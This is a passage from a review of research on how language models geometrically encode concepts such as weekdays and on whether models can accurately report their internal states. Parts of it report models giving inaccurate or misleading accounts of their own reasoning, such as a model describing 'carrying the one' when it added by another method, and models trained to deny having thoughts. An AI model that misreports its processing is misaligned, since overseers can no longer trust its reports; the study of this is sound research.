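Other researchers have since found ways to steer without labelled averages or a fitted curve. Oozeer and colleagues train a small network to place activations so that the distances between them match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The resulting paths stayed closer to natural answers than those of either older method for weekdays and months, but strayed further for letters and ages. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the model itself how much any small change to an activation would shift the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies the same measure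 to many models.

### Grids that the model learns from the prompt

The weekday circle probably comes from the training text, and so might the match between activations and answers. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a structure the model could not have learned in training. They assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the places on a 5 × 5 grid. They then gave the model a random walk over the grid, a list of 2,048 words in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After enough of the walk, the model predicts neighbours of the current word, and its activations for the 25 words form a slightly domed grid.

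The researchers fitted one surface to these activations and another to the output distributions. Distances along the two surfaces correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines through activation space. Steering along one dimension of the surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little change of column, while steering along the other moved them sideways. For a cylinder, made by joining two opposite edges of a 9 × 9 grid, the correlations were 0.99 along the surfaces and 0.81 for straight lines. A model can therefore build such a shape while reading a prompt, and its predictions follow it. However, the researchers had to supply each word's position on the grid to fit the surface.

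A second dimension also appears in the weekday activations of a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Wurgaft and colleagues asked it questions with steps of up to 20 days. The model was less certain when the steps were larger, and its activations formed a stack of circles, one for each range of step sizes. In the three smallest ranges, steering round the circle still moved the model's answer through the days in order, but the probability was more spread out in each larger range. So an activation's position can affect both which day the model names and how confident it is.

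Wurgaft and colleagues report matching shapes for a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Linear steering blurred the car in the predicted frames, while manifold steering moved it smoothly up the hill. The correlation of 0.99 in this case means little, though, because they calculated the "answers", a distribution over the car's positions, from distances between the activations.

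### What the researchers measured

All the language experiments measure a probability distribution over possible answers. The prompts are about calendars, letters, ages and random walks, and none are about the model itself. If the model had started to reply "my weekdays lie on a circle", the measure would have counted "my" as "other". The experiments therefore test first-order readout, and they provide evidence that an activation's position on the weekday curve, late in the network, affects which day the model names. They don't test whether the model can report that position or that the curve exists.

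The circle is also visible in the model's answers. Someone with no access to the activations could find it by asking all 49 questions, recording the probabilities and calculating the distances between them. The circle would be a real fact about the model, but the person who did the calculation would be the one describing it. Finding the circle also requires combining the distributions for all seven days. If the model gives 90% to Thursday and 4% each to Wednesday and Friday, that shows only that Thursday has two close neighbours.

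People's mistakes can be informative in the same way. Wurgaft and colleagues mention a finding that people who are wrong about what day it is most often name a neighbouring day. A psychologist who collected enough of these mistakes could infer that people store the days in an order. But someone who says "Tuesday" on a Wednesday is making a claim about the day, not describing her memory.

The smooth movement from day to day also depends on the choice of layer, since Gupta and colleagues found step-like changes when they steered at layer 2. Layer 28 is only a few layers from the output, so an activation there is already close to being the answer in another form, and some match between the two is expected.

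Wurgaft and colleagues mention two further limits that matter for self-description. In their tasks, the possible answers are the concept's own values, so the concept's arrangement shows up directly in the answers. They don't know whether this would hold for an abstract concept such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, which has no short list of answer words like the seven days. They also measured only the next token, but even a short self-description is a sequence of tokens.

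### Could the shared shape help a model describe itself?

There is still a serious argument that a model could describe how it encodes weekdays. Its self-description depends on activations, just as its answer "Thursday" does. If the arrangement of those activations affects which answers the model tends to give, those tendencies carry information about the arrangement. If the model also had access to which wrong days it tends to give, it could infer that its weekdays form a loop. A description based on that inference could be grounded in the encoding, because a different arrangement would tend to produce different mistakes.

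The first step of the argument, that answers contain information about a particular model's encoding, has good support. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a cue word and 16 candidate words, and asked which two candidates were closest in meaning to the cue. Each of 5,000 nouns served as a cue and was tested against all the others, which took about 1.6 million trials per model. The study treated two cues as similar if the model tended to choose the same words for both, and compared these similarities with those between the model's activations. The choices helped to predict similarities between activations for held-out words, even after the study controlled for the average similarities in the other seven models, so they contained information specific to the model that made them.

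Far fewer judgments can also reveal a shape. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers ask a model to rate the similarity of pairs of items, then apply multidimensional scaling, which places the items in space so that their distances match the ratings. In one case, the best arrangement was a helix for both people's and models' ratings.

But in both studies, the researchers assembled the shape. The model made each judgment separately, and no prompt showed it all the judgments together or asked what pattern they formed. To assemble the shape of its own weekday answers, a model would need access to its own probabilities, which it can't get from the text. Once the software has picked "Thursday", the reply doesn't show that Friday had a 4% probability. Attention helps only a little, because a layer at a later position can read only what the layers below it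 have computed. The circle of answers forms late in the network, so only the last few layers could read it.

A model might instead have learned to predict its own tendencies without reading them off. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open models for special knowledge of themselves. The questions covered grammar and next-word prediction, where a model's answers can be checked against the probabilities it assigns to text. Two models that have learned the same language will agree about a great deal even if neither has special self-knowledge, so Song tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could. Song found no evidence of such knowledge.

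That is a null result for models available in early 2025, and it doesn't show that the ability is impossible. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) makes this point and cites evidence that some models can recognise text they have written. That skill is different from knowing one's probabilities for the days of the week, but it suggests that models may have some knowledge of their own tendencies.

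A model may also be unable to use a shape for anything except the task that produced it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four open models, using random walks over grids and lines. The models reliably continued a walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their activations reflected the grid at least as well as in the first case.

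Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a new task on the same grids. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of an unstated rule, such as "move two places down", and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Even in the best cases, on a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt instead stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on such grids. So these models could work out the rule, but they mostly failed to apply it when the grid was present only in their activations. Leading models that write out their reasoning had some success but were not reliable either. Asking a model to describe the grid's shape would be another new task of this kind.

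## Whether the points between weekdays mean anything to the model

Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday follows a fitted curve, and the halfway point lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. That point might represent Tuesday night, doubt about whether the day is Tuesday or Wednesday, or nothing. The "continuous manifold assumption", as Gupta and colleagues call it, is that every point on such a curve represents some value of the concept. They tested it on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring.

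The assumption holds only if some text produces activations between the days and those activations affect later layers as an intermediate value would. A smooth response to steering does not establish either condition. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of steering a model gradually from its representation of love to its representation of the logician Gödel. Even if the model's language changed smoothly and reproducibly along the way, we would know only how the halfway point affects the output, not what it means.

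### Sensitivity as a sign of a natural state

A model's sensitivity to small changes in an activation is one clue to whether that activation is natural. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". They moved the activation at the last token from one prompt's value to the other's in small steps. The output hardly changed near the activations that the real prompts had produced, but it switched abruptly between them. Untrained models showed no such pattern, and the switch became sharper with more training and in larger models.

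The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the output of the MLPs constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention made little difference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) again reports that natural activations withstand small disturbances, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that artificial activations drift towards natural regions as they pass through the layers.

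Gupta and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity all around the weekday circle. Let x be the activation at the weekday's token after layer 2, and y the activation at the end of the sentence at layer 28. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each number in y changes per unit of change in each number in x. Its overall size is

‖J‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² ).

A large value means that a small change at layer 2 causes a large change 26 layers later. In Llama 3.1 8B each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the table has almost 17 million entries. The researchers estimated the table's overall magnitude instead of calculating every entry.

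They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of questions about weekdays, which have to be answered with one of seven names and so might themselves push the model towards seven separate states. They fitted the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did, and measured sensitivity at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity also stretched inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

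The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them, for changes in different directions.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined (‖J‖) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the weekday space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

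The large ratios along the ring show that the output changes from one day to the next mostly in the gap between them. They are weaker evidence that the gaps are unnatural, because the output has to change somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. The other directions are a better test of this, because a natural state should be robust to disturbances unrelated to weekdays. In those directions, the effect is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

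### Steps at layer 2 and a smooth slope at layer 28

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at constant speed from layer 2, the output stayed nearly the same close to each day and changed quickly between days. This contrast grew over the following layers, so it arises at least partly before the model converts its last activation into words.

They got the same steps at layer 2 with the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the answer's position in layer 28 produced a smooth change, as in the original experiment. Few layers remain after layer 28 to alter the result, whereas the many layers after layer 2 can amplify some differences and suppress others. The smooth transitions at layer 28 therefore don't show that the model uses the points between weekdays.

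This comparison changes what the circle encodes as well as the layer. The circle at the weekday's token encodes the day in the question, while the circle at the last token encodes the answer. Researchers can't compare the two at the same depth, because steering the last token has no effect before layer 18, and steering the weekday's token no longer works by layer 22.

The steps might also come from the vocabulary, which has a separate token for each day and none for anything in between. To check, Gupta and colleagues excluded the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it) from the model's output. The overall change became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not names of days, and were no more similar to those names than random tokens. The weekday names therefore account for a good part of the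 pattern, but not all.

### Time of day

A point between two weekdays would most plausibly represent a time of day. Engels and colleagues found nothing between adjacent days in their first plots. They then found a shift with phrases such as "very late on Monday", which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

If the points between weekdays represented times of day, 24 hours would correspond to about 51 degrees, and moving from noon to midnight should turn the activation by about 26 degrees. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The activations shifted in the expected direction, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts seen with times may have nothing to do with time.

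Llama encodes clock time at the weekday's token almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. The main direction along which activations vary with the hour is at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lies outside it.

A steering experiment tested whether the small remainder matters. The prompts stopped just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time to calculate the average hour it predicted. Steering "Wednesday" along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The researchers also moved the activation equally far along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the component along the ring. This made the predicted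 time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it. Moving it in a random direction changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

This is the most convincing experiment because it doesn't depend on what low sensitivity means. The model could clearly change its prediction in response to an intervention of that size, but it didn't respond to movement along the ring.

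### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the model is unsure which of the two is right. Representing uncertainty this way would work less well for days further apart, because Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday on the circle, so the angle alone couldn't distinguish "Monday or Wednesday" from "Tuesday".

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other, through an even split, to the reverse. They read Llama's activations at the final full stop, after the model had processed both days.

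As the prompts made the day less certain, the activations moved towards the centre along one of the two days' spokes. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt clearly indicated one day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When a prompt favoured the second day, 76 to 95% of the activations were on that day's spoke. This part of the model's geometry therefore seems to contain a graded quantity that runs along the spokes rather than around the ring.

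A simple average would have hidden this result. If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average falls between the two, where there may be no activations. The researchers therefore separated the two groups before averaging. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern, although the numerical versions lay closer to the centre. The spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for pairs like Monday and Tuesday, which lie on either side of each gap.

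### Weekdays in ordinary text

The gaps might still represent something that nobody has thought to test. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and analysed the rest.

At first sight, the activations seemed to fill the gaps. Those for the same weekday were scattered around their average with a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, when the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. This scatter could come from activations moving around the ring, or from a shift that the preceding text applies to every day alike. The researchers separated the two by replacing the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. If z_d is the activation for day d after a given text, they calculated

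z_d − (z_Mon + z_Tue + … + z_Sun)/7.

This removes whatever the seven versions have in common. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the ring's radius, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Different texts had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it, so an activation that appears to lie between Monday and Tuesday may be an ordinary Monday in an unusual context.

The search can't capture any effect of the words after a weekday, because every excerpt ends at the weekday and attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. In "Monday night" or "Monday or Tuesday", the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the words that follow.

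### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the sensitivity measurements because researchers don't yet know what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural states. The spline is also just one way to join seven points, and a different curve might pass through less sensitive regions. That objection supports their main concern, though, because if the result depends on how someone draws the curve, the parts between weekdays can't be taken as a fact about the model.

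Their most important reservation is that there are only seven weekdays. A concept with so few values is especially likely to have separate states, however the model arranges them. The result gives a reason to test other fitted curves, but it doesn't show that those curves also have empty gaps.

Some concepts clearly have values in between. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that bell curve, which the researchers call the model's belief about where the numbers come from. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation, a measure of the curve's width, at 100. The activations formed a smooth, curved band ordered by the mean.

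When the concept is the mean of a set of numbers, anyone who doubts that the points between 350 and 400 mean anything can draw new numbers with a mean of 375 and see where the model's activations fall. Sarfati and colleagues contrast such a concept with a list like cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, where there is no reason to expect anything in between. Weekdays have an order that this list lacks, but they are also separate items.

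Steering to a midpoint also gave a meaningful result. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations along the curve from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's output at the midpoint was close to a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the original width. Moving along a straight line also gave a mean of 500, but made the bell curve much wider. However, they steered at the last layer, where a smooth response is easiest to get. Gupta and colleagues leave tests of continuous concepts to future work, so it is still unknown whether these beliefs would respond smoothly to steering at an early layer.

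The model's updates don't follow this curve either. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its bell curve first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The points on a fitted curve can therefore represent meaningful values even if the model doesn't move along the curve when it updates.

Temperature is an everyday example of a continuous concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used 150 prompts about outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and found that the activations lie along a line. They grouped the values into at most ten ranges and steered through points between the averages. Many real temperatures fall between those averages, so researchers can compare the steered points with activations from actual prompts.

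### Scoring a description of the ring

If Llama 3.1 8B wrote "my weekdays form a continuous ring", a grader who relied on the smooth transitions at layer 28 would probably mark the statement as correct. After the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the grader should probably mark the same statement from the same model as false. "My weekdays lie on a circle" would still be true if it referred to the order of the seven clusters.

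Before scoring any model's statement, graders need to agree on a description of the encoding. It has to specify the layer and token position, because the circle for the day in the question and the circle for the answer respond differently to steering. It also has to specify whether "shape" means the arrangement of the activations or the arrangement of the directions that probes use to read them, a distinction made by Sarfati and colleagues. The two arrangements can differ for the same belief, so a model could describe one correctly while a grader checks the other.

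*MAxBench* (2026) offers one way to check a proposed account. Its test samples points from a geometry, including points between the averages, and inserts them into the model. The resulting outputs should all be valid instances of the concept and together cover its full range. The weekday ring could pass this test even if the points between weekdays represent nothing. If later layers treat every point between Monday and Tuesday as one of those two days, every sample will still produce a weekday. To score the word "continuous", a grader would also need evidence that the points in between stand for something. The clock-time experiment tested for this and did not find such evidence.

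## What models say when asked about their own internal states

Once graders agree on how a model encodes or computes something, they can compare that with what the model writes about itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this comparison for an addition problem. The model answered correctly but gave an incorrect description of how it had reached the answer.

### Carrying the one

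In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the model had used a different one.

To find out how the model added 36 and 59 to get 95, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can label. They then traced which features influenced which others and found two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated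 a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Llama 3.1 8B also partly separates the last digit from the rest, on its circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

The model's reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But it got the tens digit from the approximate path, not from a carried 1.

The researchers had first traced a shorter prompt that contained just the sum. The request for an explanation came after the 95 and so could not have affected it, but the conversational wording of the sum might have. When they traced the 95 again in the full conversation, they found the same features.

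Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people explained their own methods. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct, and no text describes the resulting method. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model computes its explanation after giving the answer, and nothing guarantees that this later computation uses the state that produced the answer. The model could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer itself, "95".

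If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, its wording can't show whether the model ignored that influence when it wrote the explanation or used it without mentioning it. The tracing by Lindsey and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it covers how the model computed 95 but not how it wrote the explanation.

This is also a single example from an old model. The researchers' method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The traced paths belong to the imitation network, so researchers have to check them against the original model. In one check, they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 while Claude was completing the year of a journal citation. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses that feature to get the last digit.

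*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested newer models, but on decisions instead of arithmetic. A second model predicted what the first would do in a slightly altered case, with and without the first model's explanation of its original choice. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, nothing in one model's explanation indicated that the model would swerve if the pedestrians' genders were swapped, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation. Newer models can therefore give useful information about what affects their choices, but describing those influences is easier than describing the steps of a computation.

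### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, later proposed four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. The table applies them to a model that says "I am thinking of Thursday".

| Criterion | Requirement | How the weekday report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | The activations represent Friday |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The model would have said "Thursday" whatever day its activations represented |
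| Internality | The state influences the description without passing through the model's earlier output | The model reads "Thursday" in its own earlier reply |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in this state before or while it describes it | The state merely makes "Thursday" the likeliest next word |

The reply about carrying the one fails on accuracy. For a report about a weekday, researchers could test grounding by steering the activation from Thursday to Friday and checking whether the report changes. They could test internality by asking for the report before the model has written the name of any day.

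The fourth criterion is harder to test. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it likely to say "love". In response to the question, the model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence can be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model didn't recognise its own state until it finished the sentence.

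A model answers "Thursday" when its late layers turn an activation near Thursday's point on the circle of days of the week into a word. If those layers also complete the sentence "I am thinking of", they produce a first-order readout phrased as a self-description. Steering the model to Friday would change the sentence, so the sentence would pass the test for grounding, but that wouldn't show that the model recognises what it is thinking about.

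Lindsey's solution is to ask a question that can't be answered by naming the concept, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. An activation that makes the model more likely to say "Thursday" wouldn't obviously make it more likely to say "yes". If the model answers yes when researchers have altered its activations and no when they haven't, it must have registered the change in some form. Lindsey considers this evidence indirect and did not look for the metacognitive representation itself.

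### Injecting a concept

In his main experiment, Lindsey told a Claude model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He added this vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

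Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported a thought, identified the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition ruled out replies in which the model could have noticed its own odd choice of words. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well. These results predate Anthropic's current models.

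The commercial Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, where nothing had been injected, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 20% success rate. The vectors also did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make the model more likely to say yes. The model might also have said yes because that let it talk about the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. The detection rate was still 18%.

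The model failed in several ways. With the vector for "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector affected the wording but didn't lead to a report. At high strengths, its replies no longer addressed the question. With an injection at a late layer, it sometimes denied any injected thought, used the word "amphitheaters" in the next sentence, and only then reported the thought. This last kind of report fails the criterion of internality because the model could have inferred the concept from its own preceding text.

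Even the successful replies contain more than the experiment can verify. Given the vector for "constellations", the model correctly named the concept but also said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly. Other replies described emotions. Lindsey treats only the detection and the basic identification as verified, and warns that the model may have made up the rest. By the same standard, an experiment with weekdays could verify "I detect a thought about Thursday" but not a further claim that the thought felt like a point on a ring.

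In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. He inserted "bread" into Claude's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. One could do the same with weekdays by inserting "Friday" after the question about Monday and steering the earlier activations towards Friday in half the trials.

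### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

To succeed in a trial of Lindsey's experiment, a model must both detect that something has changed and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured these abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using the same method with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections but named the right concept in at most 14%. The highest rates for Llama were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

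When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, as "beach" is to "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. They attribute correct names mainly to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to say the concept's name.

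Putting the concept's name into the conversation beforehand increased how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6% to 24% at one layer, but it did not raise the detection rate by more than about 11 points at any layer. If the same process were behind both abilities, the hint should have helped them more equally.

The detection rate alone overstates the effect, because Qwen also said yes to their control questions. At many layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where it reported injections clearly more often in itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It said yes less often to control questions like this than to the question about its own injected thoughts, so the effect remains.

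*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a possible reason for the separation between detecting a concept and naming it in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. By default, a group of "gate" features makes the model answer that it detects nothing. When the researchers injected a concept at layer 37, features in the next few layers responded to the disturbance and suppressed the gates. Different concepts activated different early features, but these converged on the same gates, which explains how the model could say yes without saying what it had detected. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The study notes that it is unsurprising for a model to say "bread" after researchers add the direction for bread in a late layer.

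The ability to tell injected trials from controls appeared only after pretraining. After pretraining alone, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42% of control trials, about as often as in injected trials. Another model, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, gained the ability during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it.

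Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected and named a concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A model may have learned to deny having thoughts at all, so its denial that it has a particular day in mind is weak evidence about its activations.

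Some states may be easier to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find, for every token in the vocabulary, the direction in activation space that makes a model more likely to produce that token now or later. If h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, the method first averages over many prompts and positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ from t onwards.

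J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. Combining it with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for each token. Because J_ℓ is an average, a direction shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method found words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The study concludes that models can report and reason with a small set of representations, while most of their processing lies outside that set. The method can find single words such as "Thursday", but finding that a model is ready to say a word doesn't show that it has recognised its own state.

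Models may also be able to report something they have learned, not just a passing thought. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to have certain preferences, then asked about them in a separate conversation, where the models had no earlier choices to reread. Accurate reports appeared much later in training than the preferences. The study then disabled or froze layers to test whether the reports and the choices shared a cause, and found several lines of evidence that they did. This tests grounding more directly than comparing words with behaviour.

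### Reporting where a change happened

Injecting a concept can itself lead a model to say the concept's name, and asking where the change occurred avoids this problem. If researchers inject "bread" at the sixth of ten words, the correct answer is "6", which is unrelated to bread. A report about location is also slightly closer to a format description than "I am thinking of bread" is, because it concerns where in the model's processing the change occurred rather than what the activation represents.

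*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models on this task. Each prompt had ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and took the model's most likely first token as its answer. The text was the same in each pair of injected and uninjected runs, and the model had not yet written any reply it could reread. The table shows average accuracy over six ways of labelling the words.

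| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results depended heavily on the labels. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials, so these figures are higher than they would be for randomly chosen concepts.

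Attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, while one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When Zou and colleagues redirected those later heads to a different word, the model most often reported that word's position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. The reports therefore depended on information inside the model.

However, a location may be very easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation throughout one of nine sentences. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They asked the model which sentence had changed, and also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations.

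Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. After pretraining and the developers' further training of the base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The probe was still right 37.2% of the time when the model had random weights, before any training, so the structure of the network alone carries some trace of the injection to later tokens. A model can therefore learn to report the injection's location without a general ability to inspect itself. In the finished base model, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the accuracy of the model's answers to 37.7%.

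Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result. He altered activations, attention heads or features in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. He then asked the models whether anything had changed, how sure they were, where the change was, what kind of thing had changed and what information they had lost. He has not yet scored the answers to the last question.

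To measure detection, he compared altered runs with runs in which nothing had changed. If g is the model's score for having noticed a change, the measure is

AUROC = P(g_altered > g_unaltered) + ½ P(g_altered = g_unaltered).

An AUROC of 1 means that the score separates altered from unaltered cases perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. The models' reports scored 0.5007. Yet linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models with a calibrated intervention strength. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer after an alteration, with an AUROC of 0.647.

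Zou and colleagues used models no larger than Ferrara's, so model size alone doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ. Zou and colleagues injected named concepts and selected the ones that worked best, whereas Ferrara altered several kinds of internal component during other tasks. A model can apparently report some changes in some set-ups, and when it doesn't report a change, its activations may still contain signs of one.

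All these changes were artificial, but Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, asked about states that occur in every run. He used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small networks called experts. One question was which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". The text does not reveal the answer, but a log of the run records it.

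Geiping trained models to answer such questions, using answers recorded from the same run because training changes which experts a model uses. The models learned to answer many of the questions, including some about their uncertainty over the next token, but they did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the total weight. When two experts were almost tied, the models named one of the two but couldn't identify which had come first. The training taught them to report individual facts about their processing, but not to describe how a set of activations is arranged.

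### Are these reports really introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these experiments can't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The model's report must depend on information about its internal state that the input alone doesn't give, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own representations, such as that one of them has been altered. This condition is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

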